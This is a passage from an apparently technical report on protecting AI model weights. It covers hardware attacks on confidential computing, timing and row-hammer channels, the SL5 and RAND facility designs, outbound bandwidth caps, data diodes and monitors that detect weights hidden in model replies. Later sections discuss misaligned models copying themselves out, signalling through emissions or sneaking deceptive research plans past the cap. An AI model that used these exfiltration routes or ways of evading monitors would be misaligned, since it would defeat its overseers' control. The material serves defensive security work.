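An attacker can buy a supported server and extract its key without going near the model owner's data centre. They can then write a document containing the approved measurements and their own public key, and sign it with the extracted key. If they also have a copy of the encrypted weights, the key service will send them what they need to decrypt the model on an ordinary computer. The weights are therefore only as secure as the least physically protected machine that the service would accept.

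Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this chain. They took a key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date and used it to sign reports for software that ran without any protection. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. Requiring valid attestations from both the CPU and the GPU, as the Blackwell design does, does not help if the attacker can forge the first and get the second from another machine. One program they ran this way was a front end for a language model, so a user who checked its attestation would have sent private prompts to an unprotected machine.

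The obvious defence is a list of approved processors, so that the key service releases the weights only to machines the owner knows to be in a secure building. Intel says platform owners can identify the machines they control by their certificates, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations formally endorse their own machines. *TEE.fail* reports that several blockchain projects are already introducing such lists or checks on a machine's location. With a list, an attacker gains nothing by extracting a key from a server at home and has to reach one of the approved machines instead.

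SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. A user can verify a legitimate server but end up encrypting data for a malicious one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

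### DDRop and the missing proof of freshness

Recording traffic threatens confidentiality. DDRop, an attack that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, also threatens integrity. Its interposer makes a memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it.

The attack works because server processors do not check freshness, which is whether the data they read is the latest version. Suppose an enclave changes a permission from "allowed" to "denied". If the write never reaches memory, the old ciphertext is still there and decrypts correctly, so the enclave reads "allowed". Encryption alone can't reveal that the value is out of date because it was once genuine.

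De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop on the tables that keep Intel TDX's protected virtual machines apart, which do the same job as the stage-two tables in Amazon's isolation engine. The trusted firmware fills a new table with empty entries. When DDRop discarded those writes, the table kept contents the researchers had prepared, which let their own virtual machine reach any physical address. Under TDX's default settings, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory as plaintext, and restored the original data. The victim kept running, and its attestation showed nothing unusual.

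In a second demonstration, the team overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled. The genuine processor then signed a valid attestation report that made a backdoored program appear to be an approved one, so the attackers did not need to steal a signing key.

After Battering RAM, Intel had recommended a stronger mode called cryptographic integrity, which some of its newer server processors offer. This mode would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but attackers could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine and use it to obtain weights from a key service that trusts the measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Its effects on AMD's SEV-SNP are more limited, according to SC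 Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

DDRop is also harder to notice than TEE.fail, which had to slow the memory to suit old laboratory equipment. DDRop runs at full speed, and after one short visit to install the board, the attacker can do the rest remotely. The $159 covers only parts, and the research behind the board must have cost far more. But the team has published the design, so other attackers do not have to repeat the research.

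### What a shared cache gives away

Programs that share a processor can learn about one another without touching the memory bus. The two-program machine at the start of this report became insecure once Guest had a clock, and a real processor's cache creates the same problem.

In a simplified example, two programs, Guest and Vault, share a cache with two slots. Guest reads its own data until both slots are full. Vault then reads an address that uses slot 0 if its secret bit *w* is 0 and slot 1 if *w* is 1, which pushes Guest's data out of that slot. When Guest reads its data again, one read is slow because the data has to come from main memory. Guest can work out *w* from which slot was slow, without ever reading Vault's memory.

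seL4's confidentiality proof does not rule this out. Let a state *s* consist of *m*, the memory and registers that the specification describes, and *c*, the contents of the cache. The theorem covers obs(*s*), which depends only on *m*, whereas the time a read takes depends on *c* too. Two runs with different secrets can look identical to Guest in *m*, exactly as the theorem requires, and still differ in *c*.

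seL4's developers have built a countermeasure they call time protection. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains its three parts:

- The kernel partitions caches outside the processor core, so that each domain has its own share.
- It flushes the caches and other hidden state inside the core whenever it switches domains, by overwriting them with fixed content.
- It pads each switch to a fixed length of time.

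Padding is necessary because the time a flush takes can depend on what the last domain did. For example, if flushes take between 3 and 9 microseconds, code in the next domain could use the timing to infer something about the last domain's activity. The kernel can hide this variation by always waiting until 10 microseconds have passed. The fixed time has to cover the slowest possible flush, so the kernel's developers need reliable information about the hardware.

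One-way communication is especially difficult to secure. Suppose an importer may pass files to a component that holds the weights, but nothing may flow back. They share a page of memory that only the importer can write to. When the other component reads the page, it changes the cache's contents, and the importer can detect this by timing its own next access. Erasing the page also leaves a trace. Sison concludes that the kernel must be able to flush selected parts of a partitioned cache, which requires hardware that supports this.

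Operators can test time protection in seL4 today, but there is not yet a proof of it for the complete kernel. An experimental version of seL4 had time protection by 2019 and was tested on Arm and x86 processors. A RISC-V version with extra hardware support followed in 2023. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) aims to cover time protection by building on the existing information-flow proofs. In July 2026 Sison was still presenting how to carry out that verification, and Trustworthy Systems lists the formal description of the mechanisms as work in progress.

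Time protection also does not extend beyond the CPU. An inference engine that shares cache blocks between users creates its own timing channel. Suppose a long opening text normally takes 200 milliseconds to process, but only 20 if the engine has already stored the results. An attacker who guesses the beginning of another company's confidential instructions can send the guess and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody used the same text recently. Operators can prevent this by giving each customer a separate part of the cache, but the engine must then compute common openings once per customer.

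### Reading encrypted replies by their length

An observer outside the data centre, such as an internet provider, can measure traffic too. Encryption hides a message's contents but usually not its length, and chat services often send each token as soon as the model produces it.

Suppose a reply reads "Your test was positive", and the service sends each word in its own packet. Counting the spaces before them, the words are 4, 5, 4 and 9 characters long. If encryption adds 30 bytes to each packet, an observer sees packets of 34, 35, 34 and 39 bytes and can subtract 30 to recover the lengths. The lengths don't distinguish "positive" from "negative", which are equally long, but over hundreds of tokens, the lengths and the pauses between packets form a pattern that can reveal the topic.

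Microsoft researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack they named Whisper Leak. They trained programs to recognise whether an encrypted conversation was about a chosen topic, such as money laundering, and succeeded with most of the 28 models they tested. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to replies. Services can also send several tokens together, though this makes the display less fluid, or insert dummy packets. The researchers found that each measure made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Confidential computing does not help, because the observer watches the traffic after it has left the enclave.

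Timing channels threaten the weights mostly by leaking small secrets, such as decryption keys. An attacker who controls the engine could send each token slightly early or late to signal one bit to an accomplice on the network. At 1,600 tokens per second, one server would need about 158 years to leak a terabyte of weights this way, but less than a fifth of a second to leak a 256-bit decryption key. A reply monitor that releases packets of equal size at a fixed rate would close this channel, even if it blocked none of the text.

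### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Row-hammer, the bit-flipping attack that violates the assumptions that formal proofs make about memory, also works on GPUs. University of Toronto researchers published the first such attack, GPUHammer, in 2025. It flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation card and required no physical access.

In one test, a single flipped bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. One bit among billions can do this because of how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign *s*, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*:

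value = (−1)<sup>*s*</sup> × 2<sup>*e*−15</sup> × (1 + *f*/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has *e* = 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the last bit of *f* changes the weight to about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Flipping the first bit of *e* gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 32,768. When the model multiplies an input by this weight, the result is far larger than everything the other weights contribute.

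The attacker has to run their own program on the GPU, so a user who can only send prompts cannot carry out this attack. The danger is greatest for companies that rent out the same GPU to several customers, and for operators whose inference engine an attacker has already taken over.

Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech later flipped far more bits by targeting cells from several directions. In some cases they could read and write any GPU or CPU memory, which gave them control of the Linux kernel. An attacker with this access can steal the weights as well as damage them. The researchers say an IOMMU helps protect the host.

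So far, researchers have demonstrated GPU row-hammer only on the A6000 and the cheaper RTX 3060, and nobody has reported a real-world attack. Both cards use GDDR6 memory, while most large models run on chips with high-bandwidth memory, which is built differently. The results are a reason to test those chips, but they do not show that the chips are vulnerable.

### Error correction and repeated checks

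Nvidia advised users to switch on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which slows the GPU by roughly 10 per cent. ECC stores extra bits from which the hardware can reconstruct damaged data. The simplest version would store three copies of every bit and use the majority value. If one flip turns 000 into 010, the hardware still recovers the 0, but if two flips turn it into 011, the hardware wrongly "corrects" the bit to 1. Real codes use far fewer extra bits, but they too can correct only a limited number of flips. Sims reports that the newer attacks flip so many bits that ECC only slows them down.

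Memory makers have two further defences. Target Row Refresh renews the charge in rows next to heavily used ones, but aggressive attacks can overwhelm it. Refresh Management works better. It makes the memory controller pause when a row is too active. It is part of the DDR5 and GDDR6 standards, but studies suggest that CPUs with DDR5 controllers do not yet use it.

Operators can add a software check in which the inference engine stores a fingerprint for each small section of the weights and keeps rechecking the sections as it runs. This could catch a bit that flips an hour after the weights load, which the signed-hash check proposed for inference engines would miss because it would examine the weights only during loading. If the engine takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token and checks a thousandth of the weights each time, it covers the whole model every 20 seconds. This adds about 0.1 per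 cent more memory reads, plus the work of computing fingerprints. When a section fails the check, the engine reloads it from a clean copy.

Some replies could still be wrong during those 20 seconds. The check is also only useful while the attacker cannot change the fingerprints or the checking program. It would catch the single bit flip in the GPUHammer test, but an attacker who can write to any memory could switch it off unless it runs on separate hardware.

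### When is a physical attack out of scope?

Nvidia gave its customers steps to take against row-hammer. Intel and AMD responded to the interposer attacks mainly by saying that they had never promised protection against them. Intel assigned no CVE identifier to WireTap or Battering RAM because its memory encryption was never meant to provide integrity against physical attackers, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies took this position on DDRop too.

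When a software attack threatened SEV-SNP, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* listed a CVE identifier and a schedule of fixes, which a company's usual scanning and patching would pick up. An interposer attack without an identifier may never appear in such a scan. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates as an extra layer of defence against another attack that needs physical access. That flaw was in firmware, which is much easier to change than a memory encryption engine.

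*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, argues that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks from the threat model, since someone with special equipment and access to the running machine can break the guarantees. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves should protect against. De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar point about products that are supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider". They list technicians, tampering during delivery and orders from law enforcement as ways an interposer could get into a server.

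The exclusion of physical attacks is hardest to defend when the customer owns the machine and can open it at any time, as with OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest. A developer who sends weights there should assume that a determined customer can extract them with some expertise and a few hundred dollars in parts. Attestation still makes copying harder and more clearly deliberate, which may be enough for a model of moderate value.

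On a rented machine, confidential computing still protects the customer against an intruder in the provider's network or an administrator who works remotely, but it no longer gives much protection against a technician with access to the racks or against the provider itself. A customer who needs that protection has to rely on the provider's locks, cameras and staff checks, and should restrict the weights to specific processors in that building.

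A model's owner that runs its own guarded facility can reasonably rely on the guards to stop physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist interposers better, because somebody has to install the board in person. The owner should still inspect servers on arrival, since an interposer could have been installed before delivery.

Security guards cannot stop hardware attacks that work without physical access, and researchers keep finding ways to carry out physical attacks through software. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes a script that rewrites the configuration chip on some consumer memory modules. The computer then uses two addresses for the same memory, which attackers could previously achieve only by opening the machine. Makers can prevent this by write-protecting the chip, and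 server buyers can check for that protection before they order.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) bears more directly on AI servers. It demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker can then sign in the server's name while the server appears fully updated. A list of approved machines would not help if it included a Milan server that the attacker had taken over remotely, so owners of valuable models should leave Milan servers off the list.

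## SL5 and the secure inference data centre: designs for whole facilities

An attacker needs physical access to a server to install an interposer, and must run a program on the GPU to use GPU row-hammer. The designers of a whole facility can try to prevent both by controlling who enters the building, which code runs inside it and how fast data can leave. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the sites that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold the weights, the algorithms and the training data in one place.

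Two designs for whole facilities appeared in 2026. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wrote its draft standard for a company that is still training and studying its models. RAND designed its secure inference data centre for a finished model that only answers questions.

### Whom the draft standard is meant to stop

The Task Force began in March 2025 and includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. It wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues therefore limited version 0.1, from March 2026, to measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staff programmes. They expect later versions to add most of the ordinary controls that a high-security site needs.

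The assumed attacker is the one in RAND's definition of SL5, who has about 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. The standard's main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than from selling access to it.

This explains their most drastic requirement, an air gap. The "SL5 Network", where the company develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models, has no connection to any outside network, so a public chatbot could not run there. If the company also sold access to the same model, it would need copies of the weights on servers outside the air gap, and a thief would do better to attack those.

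Besides preventing theft of weights, the draft aims to protect research code, which could help a rival build a similar model, and the models' inputs and outputs. Unlike RAND's levels, it also covers integrity and availability.

### Weight enclaves

Within the SL5 Network, every system with direct access to protected weights sits in a smaller isolated segment called a weight enclave. (This is a group of machines, unlike the enclaves of confidential computing.) The draft sets different rules for each area:

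| Area | What happens there | Which code may run |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals | Only code that staff have tested and signed |
| Rest of the SL5 Network | Research experiments, work with less sensitive models | Unreviewed code too, in confined machines with few privileges |
| Staging area | Screening of data from outside | Screening tools |

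Nobody may program interactively inside a weight enclave. A researcher changing even one line of an inference engine has to test the new version elsewhere and have it signed before it can run there. An attacker who exploits a bug in the engine would also have trouble starting their own programs, though they could still misuse the approved ones.

The rest of the network exists so that research can continue. For example, a protected model in the enclave could write a plan for an experiment. The plan would leave the enclave, and a less capable model outside would turn it into code and run it in a confined machine. Because the code runs away from the weights, it would not need the full review.

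A network can include several sites, even an office in San Francisco, provided each site meets the standard. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so a flaw in one does not expose the data. Each weight enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly.

Data from outside is harder to handle, because a poisoned document can do damage after passing through every lock. Thiergart and colleagues require automatic screening in the staging area and human review of suspicious items, but they concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Under their draft, the company also records which detector version screened which data, so that it can rescreen old data when detectors improve.

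### Walls, racks and emissions

All equipment on the SL5 Network is kept in "Red Zones", which follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms with classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier. Windows, wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, except for sealed and shielded windows where safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

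Electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. Governments call the study of these signals, and the defences against them, TEMPEST. The draft requires shielding around the whole zone and a second layer around each rack in a weight enclave. The rack has to weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels. Where *P* is the power of the signal:

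reduction in decibels = 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(*P*<sub>inside</sub> / *P*<sub>outside</sub>)

A reduction of 100 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10<sup>10</sup>, so a one-watt signal inside the rack leaves it as a tenth of a billionth of a watt. Thiergart and colleagues want this reduction partly to stop spies from picking up emissions with antennas. They also suggest that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages out.

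The draft leaves open whether racks could meet a weaker specification, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It also lets the company's own security chief certify the site. An AI company in a hurry has an obvious reason to approve its own building, and the draft leaves open whether self-certification gives real assurance compared with government accreditation.

### What the accelerators would need

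Inside the enclave, the draft assumes that attackers may control the host computer or tap the cables, and asks for accelerators that protect the weights anyway:

| Feature | Attack it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| The accelerator can deny the host access to its memory | A compromised driver or operating system reads the weights |
| Accelerators authenticate one another and encrypt the links between them | Somebody taps a cable or connects a false accelerator |
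| The accelerator accepts only signed firmware and programs | Altered firmware switches off the other protections |
| The chip detects tampering, and may then erase its data | Somebody opens the chip to read plaintext weights |
| A key built into the chip proves its identity | Another machine poses as the accelerator |

Current chips have only some of these features. The main gaps, described in the section on confidential inference, are Blackwell's reliance on the CPU's enclave and the lack of protection against physical and composition attacks.

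A buyer cannot add the missing features once the maker has completed the chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to negotiate while the next generation is still being designed, then to test a sample of the delivered chips, for example to check that they reject unsigned firmware. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. An AI company can build the facility's walls itself, but for this part of SL5 it depends on a few chip makers that have many other customers.

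### A hardware cap on outbound data

The standard's most original measure is a device at the edge of each weight enclave that physically limits how many bits can leave per second. It is meant for the case where every other defence has failed, since even an unnoticed attacker would need a long time to get the weights out. The limit has to be in hardware because an intruder could change a software setting.

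If a model has *N* weights of *b* bits each, and an attacker sends different parts of it out of *M* enclaves that each allow *R* bits per second, the theft takes:

*T* = (*N* × *b*) / (*M* × *R*)

A trillion weights at 8 bits each make 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. One enclave sending at 1 Mbit/s needs about 93 days to transmit them. The attacker can shorten this by compressing the weights or by breaking into more enclaves that hold the same model. VentureBeat lists 4-bit inference speeds for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, so the attacker could run a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight directly on those chips, probably with some loss of quality.

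| Case | Cap of 1 Mbit/s per enclave | Cap of 100 kbit/s per enclave |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave, 8 bits per weight | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| One enclave, 4 bits per weight | 46 days | 1.3 years |
| Ten enclaves, 8 bits per weight | 9 days | 93 days |
| Ten enclaves, 4 bits per weight | 5 days | 46 days |

The draft sets no figure for *R*, and more legitimate traffic requires a higher one. A server that produces 1,600 tokens per second, at up to 17 bits per token, needs about 27 kbit/s. A cap of 100 kbit/s is enough for three such servers, and a cap of 1 Mbit/s is enough for 36. A large public service with a thousand servers would need about 27 Mbit/s, and at that rate an attacker could extract the 8-bit weights in three and a half days. An attacker who controls the engine could use the full rate, even if honest replies normally take up most of it, by sending weights in place of replies.

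The formula also gives the highest safe cap on each enclave's output. If the company has ten enclaves, assumes the weights would be stolen at 4-bit precision and wants to delay the theft by at least a year, each enclave must send less than 13 kbit/s. That is under half the output of one busy server. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output the company needs. They suggest processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's "thinking" tokens before a reply leaves. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the traffic to an eleventh.

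Some valuable data is too small for the cap to protect. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) called algorithmic secrets harder to secure than weights because they may amount to a few lines of code. Ten kilobytes of code would leave in less than a second at 100 kbit/s. A decryption key would leave even faster, so the company must not keep encrypted copies of the weights anywhere less secure. A secret model fine-tuned from a public one can also be hard to protect with the cap. If the difference between the two fits into an adapter with a billion 8-bit weights, it can leave in about two hours at 1 Mbit/s.

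When the company has to move more data than the cap allows, the draft requires it to use encrypted physical media. A single drive can hold the whole model. The security of these transfers depends on the people who approve and carry the drives.

At least one AI company already uses such limits in some form. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its models in May 2025, it announced preliminary controls on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, also citing the large size of the weights. It did not say how low the limits were.

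### Detecting weights hidden in replies

With a cap in place, a theft takes weeks or months, but the defender still has to notice it. An attacker who controls the engine could hide the weights in replies that look normal, a technique known as steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes monitoring the replies for this. A language model produces its output by a well-defined process, and hiding data in the output requires departing from that process.

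An engine picks each token using the model's probabilities and a random number. A monitor on a separate, trusted machine with the same weights, prompt and random numbers could therefore compute which token an uncompromised engine would have chosen. Its output should differ from the monitor's result only when candidate tokens are nearly tied, so an attacker who wants to pass the check can choose freely only in those cases.

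If one token in a hundred is a near-tie between two options, the attacker can send one bit per hundred tokens instead of 17 bits per token. With a thousand servers each producing 1,600 tokens per second, stealing a terabyte would take about 16 years instead of less than four days. The trusted machine has to supply the random numbers, because otherwise the attacker could try many of them until a correctly generated reply happened to contain the bits they wanted to send. *Verifying LLM Inference* models the theft as a formal game between attacker and defender and derives limits on how much can leak.

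*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses when to raise the alarm. An operator who checks the results after every reply will eventually see a suspicious run by chance. A test is "anytime-valid" if the probability of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often the operator checks.

Such a test can work like a bet against the server's honesty. Suppose an honest server differs from the trusted machine on 1 per cent of tokens, and the operator wants to detect a rate of 2 per cent. A score starts at 1. Each mismatch multiplies it by 2 (0.02/0.01), and each match multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the server is honest, the chance that the score ever reaches a million is at most one in a million. If the server differs on 2 per cent of tokens, the score reaches a million after about 3,500 tokens on average, or two seconds of output. Even at 17 bits per token, only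 about 7 kilobytes could have leaked by then.

The trusted machine used in these checks needs the weights, so it has to be in the enclave too, and an attacker who takes over both machines defeats the check. Comparing text also leaves packet timing unchecked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that removes timing signals and data hidden in network headers. It also proposes taps on every wire into and out of the cluster to record hashes of the traffic. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate facility check it without making it public. The proposal is meant to let an operator convince outsiders that it isn't running undisclosed workloads, but the gateway would also suit a weight enclave.

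### RAND's data centre for finished models

In August 2026, RAND published its design for a secure inference data centre, a facility that only runs trained models. The design splits the facility into strictly separated partitions, connects them with one-way links, and uses formally verified protocols for messages between them. The software is fixed, and few people may enter the building. RAND describes the method as going from "concept to circuit", meaning that engineers start with the facility's purpose and include only the features it requires.

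Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, show how a team can arrive at a design like this. Comer works at RAND. They used STPA, a method from safety engineering that begins with the losses to prevent, before anyone discusses particular threats or controls. The team wrote down every step of a generic data centre's work, struck out whatever it could do without, and worked out what the remaining parts must and must not do. Then it repeated the process. Its main decisions were:

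| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Must the service always be available? | No, it may be intermittent and slow to reply |
| Which software and connections? | Fixed software, no networking |
| Standard or custom equipment? | Custom, for this purpose only |
| What may enter the building? | A restricted set of physical items |
| Who works there? | As few people as possible |

The team came to think of the data centre as a factory that takes in questions and ships answers. Comer and Young see little promise in the usual approach of adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre.

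Fixed software solves several problems from earlier sections. A proof about a component stays valid because nobody changes the component. Checking the order of operations, which defends against composition attacks, is much easier when the operations are always the same. And if each partition has its own computers, programs in different partitions share no cache that could leak secrets. The accelerator and its firmware would still be unverified unless the maker cooperated, but far fewer people and programs could reach them.

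The disadvantage is that flaws remain until a planned update fixes them. This would be reckless in an ordinary data centre, now that AI models find flaws so quickly, but here the operator is betting that attackers cannot reach the flaws.

### How a data diode works

The one-way links are data diodes. Owl Cyber Defense's *Comments on the Upcoming NIST Special Publication 1800-25A* cites NIST's definition of a diode as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A common type uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. Because the receiving end has no light source, no software fault or stolen password can make it send anything back.

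A firewall blocks traffic by following rules in software, which an attacker might change. With a diode, keeping the flow one-way requires trusting only a few optical parts and being sure that nobody has laid a second cable.

A diode that only lets data into the facility prevents the weights from leaving through the link, but malicious input can still get in. One that only lets data out prevents outsiders from tampering with anything through the link, but secrets can still get out.

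Ordinary network protocols don't work over a diode, because they rely on the receiver to confirm each packet and request any that were lost. The sender has to include extra data in advance instead. For two packets *A* and *B*, it can send a third, *A* ⊕ *B*, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. If *B* is lost, the receiver calculates it as *A* ⊕ (*A* ⊕ *B*). When one packet in a thousand goes missing, this cuts the proportion of pairs that lose data from about 2 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million, but increases traffic by 50 per cent.

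Diodes themselves can be cheap. SERDP-ESTCP, an environmental research programme of the US Department of Defense, looked at using them to collect data on energy savings, which staff often do by travelling to a site to fetch hard drives. It found that a diode could deliver a continuous stream of data for less than the cost of one business trip. It also warned that diodes may lack the bandwidth for data-intensive projects and may not suit systems that need a two-way connection.

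### Asking questions over one-way links

A question-and-answer service does need data to flow both ways. Engineers can provide this with two diodes, as in the patent application *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture* (2024). There, data enters a high-security area through one diode and leaves through another, and the secure side runs a formally verified microkernel. An inference service could work like this:

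1. A computer outside gives the user's question a number, puts it into a fixed format and sends it through the inward diode with spare information.
2. A small program inside rejects anything that does not fit the format and puts the rest in a queue.
3. The model answers the question.
4. A release program checks the answer's length and format, pads it to a standard size and sends it through the outward diode with the question's number.
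5. The computer outside uses the number to return the answer to the right user. If no answer arrives in time, the user asks again.

The two diodes together form a loop, so the facility no longer has a single diode's absolute guarantee of one-way flow. Someone who has taken over the engine could put commands in their questions and receive weights in the answers. Still, everything entering passes through one small program and everything leaving through another, and neither program has to support the complicated two-way protocols in which attackers often find flaws.

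These two programs are good candidates for formal verification. A specification for the release program might require it to send at most one answer per question, with at most 4,096 tokens from the model's vocabulary in each answer. At 17 bits per token, an answer can carry at most 69,632 bits, even if the engine is malicious, provided the program also controls when answers leave. An attacker who wants 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits has to ask about 115 million questions. At one question per second, that takes more than three and a half years, and an operator who knows the facility has only 200 users would notice much sooner.

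### The two designs compared

| | Draft SL5 standard | RAND's secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Training, research and internal inference | Inference with a finished model |
| Users | An AI company's own staff and models | National security, emergency response, pilot projects |
| Connectivity | No outside network; encrypted links between the company's own sites | Limited, with one-way links |
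| Updates | New code may enter an enclave after testing and signing | Fixed software |
| Main limit on leaks | Cap on outbound data | Partitions, diodes and verified protocols |
| Hardware | Needs accelerator features that current chips lack | Proven technologies |
| Ready by | 2028 or 2029 | Construction can begin now |

RAND can be more optimistic about the date mainly because its facility does less. The Task Force has to assume that researchers will keep bringing in new code, so it wants accelerators that stay secure when their host is compromised. RAND's design removes most of the ways to compromise the host. RAND says its constraints make the design unsuitable for general use. An analyst who can wait until morning can use a service that may be slow and intermittent, but some emergency work would need a faster one.

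The draft standard contains no cost estimate. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes starting with small government-backed pilots, which would run models but not train them from scratch. Such a pilot could test the technology, do sensitive work for government clients, and house a model found to be dangerous only after training. RAND's design would fit this role well. A smaller site needs fewer chips and less power, but custom equipment and proofs cost about the same for one building as for ten, so the first facility will be expensive for the amount of work it does.

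### Objections

The most concrete objection is that the draft could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Machines that train a model together must exchange gradients, the corrections each group of machines has calculated for the weights. For a trillion weights at 16 bits each, one exchange is 2 terabytes. At 1 Mbit/s it would take 185 days, and conventional training needs one at every step.

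Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may prove infeasible, and they ask for better ideas. They suggest, speculatively, exchanging gradients once a day on physical drives during reinforcement learning. A daily courier with 2 terabytes moves as much data as a 185 Mbit/s connection, so this might work for methods that tolerate a day's delay. But a file of gradients is as large as a copy of the model, and a guard can't tell which of the two an encrypted drive contains. The restriction might also be stricter than necessary, because the draft leaves open whether long-distance links can be made secure enough against a state.

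Critics can also object that these measures will slow research. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the strict separation of information common in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, and that leading engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. To address such concerns, the draft includes secure offices in cities and an area for quick experiments outside the enclaves. Nevo answers that having the option of SL5 does not by itself slow anyone down, because companies need not use every tool they develop.

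That is only partly convincing. The company has to pay for the buildings and chips beforehand, even if it never activates SL5. If it does activate SL5, the restrictions apply in full, probably during the most intense phase of competition. Activation would also take three to six months, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's own page for the project. The delay is a risk because attackers could become more than twice as capable in six months if AI's hacking ability doubles every five months, as Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate. The taskforce also thinks it likely that, on the current path, companies will automate AI research before they reach SL5.

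It is also doubtful whether private companies can do this alone. The draft says they may need the government's help to vet staff. Only governments and their contractors can buy encryption devices with the NSA's highest certification. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the purchase of Chinese components.

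Nevo also argues that companies have little economic incentive to build such facilities. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. He concludes that a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without government support, and proposes that the government own the full-scale facilities and run them through partnerships with industry, as it does with its national laboratories. This would provide the money and expertise, but it would also give one government physical control over the most capable models, which his essay does not discuss.

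### When the model is the insider

Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as insider threats. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the data centre. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to this threat. They argue that defences against state attackers cover much of it, and expect later versions to address it more directly.

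The argument works best for escape, because the air gap, the shielding and the outbound cap restrict a model that tries to copy its own weights just as they restrict a foreign agency. Thiergart said in her talk that no design could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

The bandwidth cap does not prevent sabotage by a model that does research, because such a model has to influence what happens outside its enclave. In the workflow that the draft recommends for saving bandwidth, a protected model sends out experiment plans and less capable models carry them out. A plan takes up only a few kilobytes, so it fits under the cap even if it is deceptive.

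## Attacks that use permitted access: insiders, tampered builds, poisoned models and copying through the API

A model can send a deceptive research plan out of its enclave because the facility's rules allow plans to leave. People can exploit permissions in the same way. An administrator can copy files they are authorised to read, and a customer can train a rival model on the replies they paid for.

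The access guarantees in earlier sections have roughly this form:

If user *u* performs operation *o* on object *x*, then the policy allows *u* to perform *o* on *x*.

Kernels and processors can enforce permissions, but they can't guarantee that nobody will use a permitted operation against a company's interests, because they have no information about intentions. The company can only reduce this risk by allowing fewer operations, requiring several people to approve dangerous ones, and monitoring for misuse.

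### Employees, and intruders who pose as them

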